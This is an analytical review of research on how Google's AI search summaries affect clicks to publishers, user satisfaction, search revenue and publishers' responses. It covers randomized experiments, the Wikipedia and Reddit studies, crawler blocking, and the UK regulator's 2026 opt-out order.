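| Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas | Creators, readers, developers, one platform | Enter or stay out, choose quantity | Captured revenue and developers' payments | Less content and variety | Rises if the platform chooses to summarize |

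## Testing the predictions on clicks, satisfaction and revenue

In the argument that AI summaries could lower a search engine's long-run profit, readers first visit fewer pages, and eventually search less and see fewer ads. Experiments have measured the loss of visits fairly well, but the effect on the engine's revenue is much harder to test because nobody can observe what Google would have earned without summaries.

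### Hiding summaries at random

The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. In these data, Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of other visits. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits. But Google shows summaries mainly for longer queries and questions, and somebody who asks how tall Mount Everest is might not have opened a page anyway. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for the query's length and form, though they couldn't measure every difference between queries. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one collected.

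Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided these problems by deciding at random who saw summaries. They wrote a Chrome extension that removes the summary as the page loads and moves the other results up. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome on a desktop computer, and observed each of them for up to two weeks. Google looked as usual for 396 participants, while 374 saw no summaries. The extension sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

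For people who couldn't see summaries, the extension also recorded when Google would have shown one. Google showed or would have shown a summary in about 42% of searches, with little difference between the groups, so the comparison covers the same kinds of query. More than 95% of participants in these two groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure whether there had been one.

| | Summaries visible | Summaries hidden |
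|---|---|---|
| *Searches for which Google produced a summary* | | |
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without a click to an outside site | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on ads per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| *All other searches* | | |
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Summaries therefore reduced clicks to outside sites by 38%. In a later analysis, Agarwal and Sen put the figure at 39.8%. The last row of the table is a check on the method. The extension changed nothing on these pages, and the small difference between the groups is within the range of chance. When the researchers switched the groups, the effect reversed, according to Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*

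More than 80% of the summaries appeared above all the organic results. These cut clicks by 47%, from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, whereas summaries further down the page made no difference. Moving a summary down might not restore the clicks, however, because Google chooses the position and may put summaries lower when readers are likely to want to visit a page. Clicks fell more among people over 37 and among those who felt comfortable with AI tools, but the drop was similar for men and women.

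Wang, Gleason and colleagues published a separate randomized experiment in August 2026. Its title, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, matches Agarwal and Sen's main conclusions. Liu puts the reduction in referrals at about 40% in both experiments on searches with a summary, so a fault in one team's software or sample is unlikely to explain the result. In *Examining New Research*, Lazuk (2026) discusses what the second experiment could mean for website owners.

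### The loss across all searches

A publisher's total loss of clicks also depends on how often summaries appear. Across all searches, with or without a summary, Agarwal and Sen's participants made 0.52 clicks per search when summaries were visible and 0.64 when they were hidden, a loss of 19%. Liu cites an estimate by the web analytics company Similarweb that summaries appeared on 43% of US searches in mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. If each summary removes 40% of a search's clicks, and searches with and without summaries would otherwise bring about the same number, this growth alone raised the total loss from about 6% to about 17%.

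The loss at a single site can be much smaller. The estimate of about 5% for English Wikipedia comes from comparing language editions. Google made summaries standard in the United States in May 2024 but introduced them in the European Union only in 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and about 530,000 with their French versions.

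| Visits from search engines per article per month | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

German traffic fell by 10.8% without summaries, so much of the English decline probably had other causes. English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German ones 89.2%, a ratio of 0.945, so English traffic fell by about 5.5% relative to German traffic. The French comparison gives 4.8%. This method, called difference-in-differences, attributes to summaries any change after May 2024 that affected English traffic but not German traffic. It assumes that the two would otherwise have followed the same trend.

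The results remain statistically significant only if departures from that assumption are fairly small. The trends could have diverged for unrelated reasons by up to 40% of the largest change before May for the German result, and by up to 35% for the French. The choice of language also matters. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives a fall of 16.5%. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate of about 15% from an earlier version of the study, but the current estimates are about 5%.

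A 5% loss of visits for Wikipedia is compatible with a 40% loss on searches that show a summary. If 40% of visits came from the United States and summaries appeared on 32% of the searches behind them, the total loss would be 0.4 × 0.32 × 0.4, or about 5%. The 32% is higher than the 18% of all searches that Chapekis and colleagues found to show summaries in March 2025, but an encyclopedia answers the kinds of questions for which Google tends to show them.

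Some sites may even gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which communities on Reddit, which Google's summaries often cite, attracted more comments and more commenters after exposure to summaries. The average loss of 40% per search is therefore a poor predictor of the effect on any particular publisher.

### Real readers and laboratory participants

Estimates of how often people click vary with what the researchers count. Pew counted every visit to a Google results page, so a reader who opened a result and then returned to the list counted as two visits. Agarwal and Sen counted searches and found that 40% led to an outside site when summaries were visible. An analysis by the research firm SparkToro, cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, implies that as few as 32% of US Google searches led to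 an outside site in early 2026.

All these rates are far below those in Wu and colleagues' laboratory experiment, but the model depends more on relative changes. The next table compares these changes for summaries with citations at the top of the page. In the last three rows, the laboratory figures are position biases and the figures from real searches are clicks. The two should give similar percentages if a page is equally attractive in the list and in the summary.

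| | Wu and colleagues' laboratory | Agarwal and Sen's participants |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with a click on the first result, no summary | 78% | about 23% |
| Change for the first result | −52% | −48% |
| Change for all publishers' links, including citations | −18% | −47% |
| Citations' share of the total for publishers | 43% | about 7% |

The summary cuts the first result's traffic by about half in both settings, which supports this part of Wu and colleagues' estimates. In the laboratory, citations made up for a large part of the loss, but real readers rarely use them. Radsch reports that citations accounted for about 7% of clicks to outside sites on searches with a summary, and Agarwal and Sen report about 8%.

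The low click rate on citations weakens Wu and colleagues' case for using citations before payments. If few readers click, the engine has to make citations more prominent or pay publishers more to get the same effort. Wu and colleagues' estimates of long-run profit with citations are probably also too high, because they include visits that publishers don't get from real summaries.

### Whether summaries make readers more satisfied

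At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easily they found it. The averages were 4.0 or 4.1 for all three questions, with no meaningful difference between people who had seen summaries and people who hadn't.

In Wu and colleagues' model, equal satisfaction would mean that the engine's profit hardly changes just after the launch, which is within the range they calculated. The survey result also supports the objection that the model overvalues clicks. Readers made 40% fewer clicks on the affected searches and were just as satisfied, so either the summary replaced what they would have found or the missing clicks weren't worth much to them.

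A general rating can easily miss a small benefit, however. Participants each made about 98 searches in two weeks, about 41 of which would have had a summary. If each summary saved 20 seconds, the total would be about 14 minutes, which most people wouldn't notice or reflect in a score out of five. The survey therefore can't establish the claim in the title of Radsch's article that summaries give users nothing. The experiment also didn't test whether people found correct answers.

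The group that had to use AI Mode reacted much more strongly. Its average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.2, and its members made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, fewer than people who saw ordinary results with summaries. Many uninstalled the extension or installed another one to get the usual list of links back. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the ratings may be too favourable. The departures give some support to the last link of the chain, because they show that people will take some trouble to avoid a search page they dislike. But the switch to AI Mode was sudden and obvious, whereas if publishers gradually put less work into their pages, readers would have no earlier version to compare with the new one.

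### Google's reply

Google disputes that summaries harm publishers. In 2025, its head of search said that click volume was stable and click quality had risen, but Radsch notes that the company published no evidence for this. According to MediaCat's *Publishers paying the price for Google's metamorphosis*, Google also called Pew's study flawed and said that it still sends "billions of clicks to websites every day". Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google also disputes the Wikipedia study's measure of visits.

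The experiments don't directly contradict the claim that total clicks are stable. Total clicks are the number of searches times the clicks per search, so if clicks per search fall by 19%, the total stays the same if searches grow by 23%. Searches might grow that much over several years for reasons unrelated to summaries, such as new users. Publishers would still have lost visits, because the same growth without summaries would have brought them more. Large numbers of clicks can also shift from one site to another while the total stays stable.

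The claim about quality is easier to test. Suppose that, without a summary, 100 people click on a page, and 60 stay for two minutes while 40 leave after ten seconds. The average visit lasts 76 seconds. If a summary kept away only the 40 who needed a quick fact, the average would rise to two minutes. Agarwal and Sen found that visits lasted as long with summaries as without them, and that people were equally likely to leave a site immediately. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that they were also no less likely to return to the search results. Time on a page is an imperfect measure of what a visit is worth, since a publisher may care more about whether the reader subscribes or buys something.

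Since 31 August 2026, a report in Google's Search Console has shown every site how often its links appeared in AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Search Engine Journal. The report helps publishers see whether Google uses their pages, but it can't show how many readers would have visited if there had been no summary. Google could estimate that number by repeating Agarwal and Sen's experiment on a far larger sample of its own users.

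### Why the number of searches is hard to test

If summaries make people search more, they could raise revenue even though each search brings publishers fewer visits. Agarwal and Sen found no clear increase in searches. Participants who stayed for the full two weeks made about 98 searches with summaries and 93 without, but the standard error of the difference was 8.6. The data are therefore compatible with summaries adding 22 searches per person or removing 12. According to the experiment's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), they had planned for about 1,500 participants, which would have made the estimate more precise.

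A 5% increase would be well within this range, so an experiment of this size would probably not detect it. If revenue rose in proportion, the increase would be worth about $3 billion a quarter to Google.

A larger sample wouldn't solve every problem, because people choose a search engine partly out of habit. Someone who has used Google for years won't stop after two weeks without summaries, especially if they don't notice that the summaries are missing. The experiment also included only people who already used Google as their main search engine, and it didn't cover searches on phones. It couldn't count readers who would have left Google if it had never introduced summaries, or readers who came back because of them. Because both groups used the same web, it also couldn't measure the effect of a decline in publishers' pages.

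Browsing records give some idea of how readily people move to other services. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used data from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025, when OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT. People visited an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is rough because one session can contain many questions, some of which need no web page, such as a request to rewrite an email. Sites that depend on advertising received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, so they have particular reason to worry about readers switching from Google to ChatGPT.

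Households that started using ChatGPT regularly searched more on Google, Bing and Yahoo in the first four weeks. After 20 to 30 weeks, they searched less, by about 39% of their earlier average. But people may start using ChatGPT when they begin a new job or project, which would change their need to search anyway. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change that users didn't choose, when OpenAI gave web search to people who used ChatGPT without an account on 5 February 2025. They compared 945 such households with 429 that had used Google's chatbot, Gemini, but not ChatGPT.

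The study found no overall change in conventional searches after that date, though its estimate is consistent with a rise or fall of nearly four searches a week. Conventional searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%, among households that had searched relatively little before. PPC Land reported an overall fall of 9.4% from an earlier version of the study, but that result no longer appears in the November 2026 version.

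These results make it plausible that some of Google's lighter users would move to a service that answers questions directly. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. If summaries keep light users from leaving, they protect Google's revenue, but an experiment on committed Google users is unlikely to detect this effect.

### What Google's revenue can show

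Alphabet's search revenue grew 12%, which rules out a sudden collapse of search advertising. It doesn't show whether a loss will follow, because revenue could grow this way before publishers adjust in either case.

Even if publishers had finished adjusting, the growth rate alone wouldn't show whether summaries had helped. Third-quarter revenue rose from about $56.6 billion in 2025 to $63.35 billion in 2026. Summaries cost Google about $1.7 billion that quarter if revenue would have grown by 15% without them, but earned it about $2.3 billion if revenue would have grown by only 8%. The published accounts are consistent with both cases, since growth without summaries would have depended on the economy, ad prices and the number of people online.

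Revenue can also rise while readers get less from the page. Wu and colleagues treat profitability α as constant in their model, but Google's ads inside summaries could raise it. The added revenue could hide a fall in quality for some time.

The randomized experiment gives better evidence on the immediate effect, because it includes a group without summaries. Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on ads. The average was 0.02 per search in both groups, but that figure is rounded to two decimal places, so the unrounded averages could differ by a tenth or more. They also measured clicks rather than what advertisers paid for them. The result suggests that Google neither gained nor lost much from its ads on each search, though a change of several per cent is still possible.

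Searches with a summary also brought about 0.02 ad clicks each, compared with 0.05 for other searches. In the group that could see summaries, they made up 43% of searches but, on these rounded figures, only about a quarter of ad clicks. Google's income therefore depends mostly on searches where no summary appears. If pages about history or science got worse, the direct loss of ad revenue would be small. The loss would be larger only if readers got out of the habit of using Google and searched elsewhere for flights and mortgages too.

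To test for a long-run loss, Google would have to withhold summaries from a whole subject, such as cooking, instead of from a random group of readers. Cooking sites would then keep more of their visits, and so have more reason to improve their recipes. After a few years, Google could compare the quality of the pages, the number of searches and the ad revenue with those for a similar subject that still had summaries. Rival services would still take some readers from the cooking sites, so the test would measure only the effect of Google's own summaries, which is what Google needs to know to decide whether to show them.

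### Numbers for the models

The studies can replace some of the invented or laboratory numbers in the models.

| Quantity | Estimate | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks that the top three results keep under a summary | 40 to 52% | Desktop searches; imprecise below the first result |
| Extraction rate e, all searches | about 0.19 | Counts visits, not their value |
| Extraction rate e, searches with a summary | about 0.40 | The same |
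| Revenue from one visit | 0.9 to 3.1 cents | Based on typical advertising prices |
| Position bias of the summary, p0 | 0.99 | From the laboratory only |

In Agarwal and Sen's data on summaries at the top of the page, clicks per search fell from 0.23 to 0.12 for the first result, from 0.09 to 0.04 for the second and from 0.05 to 0.02 for the third. Each result lost roughly half its clicks, so the simple case in which a summary multiplies every position bias by the same number s is a reasonable approximation, with s at about 0.5. For a page that gets all its visits from such searches, the model predicts that effort will fall by about half if the cost exponent β is 2, and by about a fifth if β is 4. For a page that loses only the average 19% of its search visits, the predicted falls are 19% and 7%.

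The estimate of revenue per visit comes from Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, who calculated what Wikipedia's lost visits would have earned a site with ordinary display ads. The recipe site in the first section earned two cents a visit, which is within this range.

We can't tell from the extraction rates how close the web is to the erosion threshold in Peyronnet's model, because the threshold also depends on publishers' other income, the cost of leaving and how fast publishers turn revenue into new pages. None of these studies measured those factors. A summary's position bias would be easier to estimate, for example by tracking the eye movements of people who search at home for their own purposes.

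Researchers also can't estimate the summary-quality function h from clicks. They would have to vary the quality of the source pages and measure how the summaries changed. The largest gap in the evidence concerns β, and only evidence on how publishers respond can narrow its plausible range.

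## Testing whether publishers cut quality or withdraw

A publisher that loses visits can spend less on its pages, change what it publishes or refuse to let Google use its work. In the models, these responses cause the long-run losses. Researchers have begun to measure the responses, mostly by counting comments, pages, job advertisements and citations, but they know much less about quality.

### Comments and posts on Reddit

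Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied Reddit, a discussion site where unpaid users write nearly everything. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but doesn't cite them in AI summaries, so these communities can serve as a comparison group. The researchers followed 70,683 general and 34,329 adult communities from January 2024 to July 2025. They dated the change to 15 August 2024, when Google extended summaries from the United States to six more countries.

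| Comments per community per day | Before 15 August 2024 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |

The difference between the two changes is 12.6 comments a day, or 12% of the earlier level in general communities. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so the growth came from additional people rather than the same people writing more. Small communities gained proportionally much more than large ones, perhaps because summaries led readers to discussions they wouldn't otherwise have found.

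Like the Wikipedia study, this comparison assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The result for comments remains statistically significant only if departures from this assumption are at most 30% as large as the largest departure before August. More than a quarter of the estimated effect comes from the decline of the adult communities.

Comments show how active readers are, but not necessarily how much new material a site supplies. Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in the number of new posts or the number of people writing them. They didn't study the quality of the discussions, so their results can't be used to test Gans's prediction that AI moves volunteers towards harder contributions.

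Before Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, summaries added about 17 comments a day in communities built on opinions and personal experience, which a summary can't easily replace, and about 8 in communities that mainly exchange facts. After the launch, they added about 5 a day in both kinds of community. Google has since merged AI Mode and AI Overviews, so the earlier gains may be a poor guide to the current effect.

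Other volunteer sites have fared worse. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Programmers who could ask a chatbot had less need to ask one another. We can't learn much from either case about commercial publishers, who need visits to pay their staff.

### What news publishers changed

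*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) provides the best available evidence on commercial publishers. Its main analysis covers 30 large news sites from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to May 2024, when AI summaries launched in the United States. It therefore shows how publishers responded to chatbots while their search traffic was still stable.

They compared the code of the news sites' pages with that of 100 large retail sites, which reflects general trends in web design.

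| Part of the page | Change relative to retail sites |
|---|---|
| Layout elements | +70% |
| Buttons and forms | +68% |
| Advertising and targeting technology | +50% |
| Images, video and other media | +41%, not statistically significant |
| Article and section elements | −31%, weak evidence |

Archived web addresses support the same conclusion. The number of new text pages fell moderately, while the number of image files grew. These publishers evidently didn't respond by publishing masses of AI-written articles. But a redesign can change the number of elements on a page without changing the journalism, so the 31% fall doesn't mean that newspapers published 31% fewer articles.

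Zhao and Berman interpret the changes as a move towards formats that language models can't easily copy. The growth in advertising technology suggests that publishers were also trying to earn more from each remaining visit, though this makes pages more cluttered for readers. Wu and colleagues' model holds revenue per click constant. If publishers can raise it, they have more reason to attract readers, which offsets part of the incentive they lose to summaries.

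To study staffing, Zhao and Berman counted job advertisements. Those for writers and editors declined more slowly than those for other jobs. This is only weak evidence against the idea that publishers cut their newsrooms first, because a publisher can dismiss reporters and still advertise as many vacancies as before.

### Why quality needs its own measurement

None of the field studies described so far, from the click experiments to the work on Reddit and newspapers, measured whether publishers' pages got worse after summaries reduced their traffic, or whether worse pages led to worse search results or summaries. These two middle steps in the argument for a long-run loss therefore still rest on theory.

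Data on budgets or staff would not be enough to test these predictions. In Wu and colleagues' model, effort x stands for quality and a publisher spends γx^β, so spending falls faster than quality. Suppose a summary halves readers' attention at every rank, close to what Agarwal and Sen found for the top three results.

| | Cost exponent β = 2 | Cost exponent β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in spending | 75% | 60% |
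| Fall in quality | 50% | 21% |

Spending falls steeply in both cases, but the loss of quality is more than twice as large when β is 2. A researcher who saw only the budgets could easily mistake one case for the other, but one who also measured quality could estimate β. For example, if a site's spending fell by 10%, a 5% fall in quality would imply a β of about 2, and a 2.5% fall would imply a β of about 4.

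AI summaries launched in America before Europe, so researchers could compare how publishers' quality and spending changed in the two places. Readers who didn't know a page's date could grade recipes or health advice published on American and European sites before and after the American launch. Archived pages already exist, but publishers would have to agree to share their accounts to show what they spent.

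### Blocking AI crawlers

Publishers have been refusing other uses of their work by AI companies since 2023. About 75% of the large news sites in Zhao and Berman's sample blocked an OpenAI crawler in their robots.txt files at some point, compared with fewer than 10% of the top retailers.

Blocking AI crawlers may have reduced traffic to large news sites. In the six weeks after these sites first blocked one, their visits were about 7% lower than those of sites that hadn't yet blocked one or never did. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one estimate was clearly different from zero. Zhao and Berman found no loss among smaller publishers, and the estimate for large ones became too uncertain to distinguish from zero after about 20 weeks.

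They suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This seems unlikely to happen within six weeks if a site blocked only crawlers that collect training data, because blocking them doesn't change a model that has already been trained. Liu cites a study by Yu-Kai Lin that is consistent with this objection. It found that news sites fell in traffic rank when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler, but not when they blocked its training crawler.

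### The British order

Until 2026, publishers had no comparable way to refuse AI summaries. They could block Google's main crawler and disappear from search, or remove the text extracts under their links, which makes people less likely to click. Liu found that only 0.2% of listings had no extract.

In October 2025, the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. On 3 June 2026, it ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI Overviews, AI Mode and its other generative AI services. Google may not rank publishers that opt out lower or display their ordinary links differently. It must also credit sources clearly in AI answers and tell publishers how often readers see and click on their links there.

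Most of the order took effect after six months, on 3 December. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages, because it said this needed more engineering work.

Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out* (2026) reported in June that Google would test an opt-out control with some British sites and then extend it worldwide. Google opened it to all sites on 31 August as a setting in Search Console. A publisher can apply the setting to a whole site or one directory, but must opt out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover together.

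### Who left in the first eleven weeks

Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that kept their rank in the ordinary results but disappeared from the summaries. For each of about 129,000 queries, the study used two US results pages from before 31 August and one from after it. It compared about 22,000 sites that block AI crawlers, and so seemed the most likely to leave, with 180,000 that block none.

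At the end of the first week, summaries still cited at least 99.5% of the sites in both groups for which Liu had full citation records. Sites did not leave in large numbers later either. Among sites that block Google's AI training and ranked on at least 20 pages, the share without any citations was 1.3% and 0.4% in the two periods before the change, and 2.4% and 0.4% in the two periods after it. The temporary rise came from eight sites, six of which Google later cited again.

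One site owner, Zyppy, has publicly confirmed leaving. Zyppy, which advises websites on search, used the setting for four weeks in September and reported that its appearances in AI features fell by more than 99% within an hour. The same drop appears in Liu's data, which supports the method. Reuters may also have left. Summaries cited it on half of the results pages where it ranked in September but on none of 108 in November, while its ordinary links looked normal. Reuters hasn't said whether it used the setting.

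Even publishers that had sued Google did not withdraw. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued over AI summaries in 2025. By November, summaries cited its sites on 43% of the search results pages where those sites ranked, up from 38% before the change.

The method would miss a site that left for a few weeks between two captures, and it might miss one that withdrew a single directory. Liu followed 423 large sites that block AI crawlers individually, and only Reuters had disappeared by November. With that sample size, the true share could still be as high as 1.3%, which is small compared with earlier refusals. At least 38% of the much-cited sites that block OpenAI's training crawler today began blocking it within 30 days of being able to.

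### Whether the result fits the theory

In Peyronnet's model, no publishers leave until the extraction rate reaches a threshold, and then the best ones leave first. Liu's result looks like the situation below that threshold. But publishers who leave in Peyronnet's model give up search completely and rely on other income, while a site that uses Google's setting still has its ordinary link on a page with a summary written from other sources.

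Suppose a site would get 100 clicks if there were no summaries. Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies that it gets about 62 when summaries appear, of which about 4 come from citations. If the site opts out alone, it loses those 4 and keeps 58. Even if summaries took 90% of the clicks, opting out alone would still reduce the site's traffic, because it would lose the clicks from citations and gain none. We therefore can't infer how close the web is to Peyronnet's threshold from the fact that almost no sites opted out.

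Publishers might still gain by leaving together. In an example with 20 equal sites that are the only sources for a topic, each would get 100 clicks instead of 62 if all of them left and Google could no longer write a summary. But a site that returned alone would get all 80 citation clicks plus its 58 ordinary ones, or 138 in total, so the agreement would break down. With ten sites, a site that returned alone would get only 98 clicks, fewer than the 100 it would get by staying out. The example assumes that a summary written from one source attracts as many clicks as one written from many. A joint exit is therefore most plausible where few publishers have the information, as in local news, and least plausible for recipes.

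The prediction that the best publishers leave first has some support from crawler blocking. Liu cites two studies in which reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers several times as often as sites that spread misinformation. But the model's explanation depends on a fixed cost of leaving, and adding a line to robots.txt costs almost nothing. Reputable publishers may instead block crawlers because they have more to sell to AI companies, or more staff who follow the subject. If Reuters did leave AI Overviews, that would fit the prediction well, since a news agency earns money by selling reports to other media, but a single unconfirmed case is not much evidence.

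### Other reasons for staying

Some publishers may have stayed in AI Overviews because of their contracts with Google. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, writes that Google reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they left. This could explain why some large newspapers stayed, but not why thousands of smaller sites did, because Google pays only about a hundred publishers for contributions to AI answers.

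A site that uses the setting may also lose more than citations. Google has begun to show Top Stories, its row of current news articles, inside some AI summaries. Southern (2026) points out in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that a site that leaves could lose its place there. For a newspaper, that place may be worth far more than an ordinary citation.

Publishers also had little information to base a decision on. Google introduced the setting before it provided figures on clicks from AI features, a problem that *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) described in June. In November, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that some publishers wanted to see those figures before they tried the setting. Google had to give British publishers the figures by 3 December, after Liu's data end. Some sites that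 stayed may therefore have only postponed the decision.

Small sites may not have known about the opt-out. Nearly two-thirds of the sites that block Google's AI training do so through a service from the internet company Cloudflare that blocks a whole list of crawlers with one click. Their owners may never have looked for a separate setting in Search Console. Large publishers are much less likely to have been unaware of the opt-out, because they had campaigned for it. Liu also found no drop in citations among news sites that had written the blocking rule themselves.

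These explanations lead to different predictions. If publishers were waiting for data, some should withdraw in the months after they receive it. If the setting is too coarse, more publishers should withdraw once they can choose individual pages. If the cause is competition for citations, neither change will affect withdrawals much.

### The dispute over remedies

Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies predicted that publishers wouldn't use an opt-out because they depend on search traffic, and Liu notes that this has held so far. In their response to the CMA's consultation, Cohen and Davies called for mandatory licensing instead. They argued that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined publishers' rights under EU copyright rules to refuse the use of their content or charge for it. Other respondents, including the publisher of the *Daily Mail*, asked the CMA to speed up its work on payment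 terms.

The CMA expects the opt-out to put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google". This can happen even if hardly any publishers opt out. Under the old arrangement, a publisher had to give up its search traffic to withhold its articles, so Google had no reason to pay. The threat to withhold them is now more credible, but its value depends on what Google would lose. The only newspaper in a town might have some bargaining power, but a site that Google can replace with the next result still has none. The number and size of payments to publishers are therefore a better measure of the order's effect than the number of sites that opt out.

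Liu suggests that payment, attribution and collective bargaining, which Peyronnet also proposes, are more promising remedies than each site's right to leave. But an agreement among competitors to withhold content could break competition law, so publishers would probably need legal permission.

Another objection is that copyright law, which applies to every AI company, should govern the use of publishers' content. The International Centre for Law and Economics told the CMA that the order risked creating two tiers of obligations, in which Google would need publishers' consent to base answers on their pages while its rivals would only have to follow general copyright law. Google made a similar complaint about heavier restrictions. The CMA replied that the order deals with problems caused by Google's position in search and is independent of copyright policy, which the British government is working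 on separately.

The objection has some force in Peyronnet's model with several engines, where each engine can use content that the others pay to sustain. A payment rule covering every engine would remove that advantage. But copyright generally protects an author's wording rather than the facts, so a summary that restates a newspaper's findings in new words may not infringe it. Even a clear right to payment does little for a publisher that can't afford to refuse Google's terms, so copyright law alone is unlikely to restore the income that pays for reporting.

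Regulators may soon have better evidence than outside researchers. Google must report to the CMA every six months in the first year on how publishers use the controls, and the CMA expects Google to publish at least a summary of each report. The CMA also plans to ask publishers how well they understand their options, which would help to distinguish publishers that choose to stay from those that don't know they can leave. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google used publishers' content in AI summaries without letting them refuse. The Commission could obtain Google's own experiments on how AI summaries affect clicks, searches and advertising revenue.
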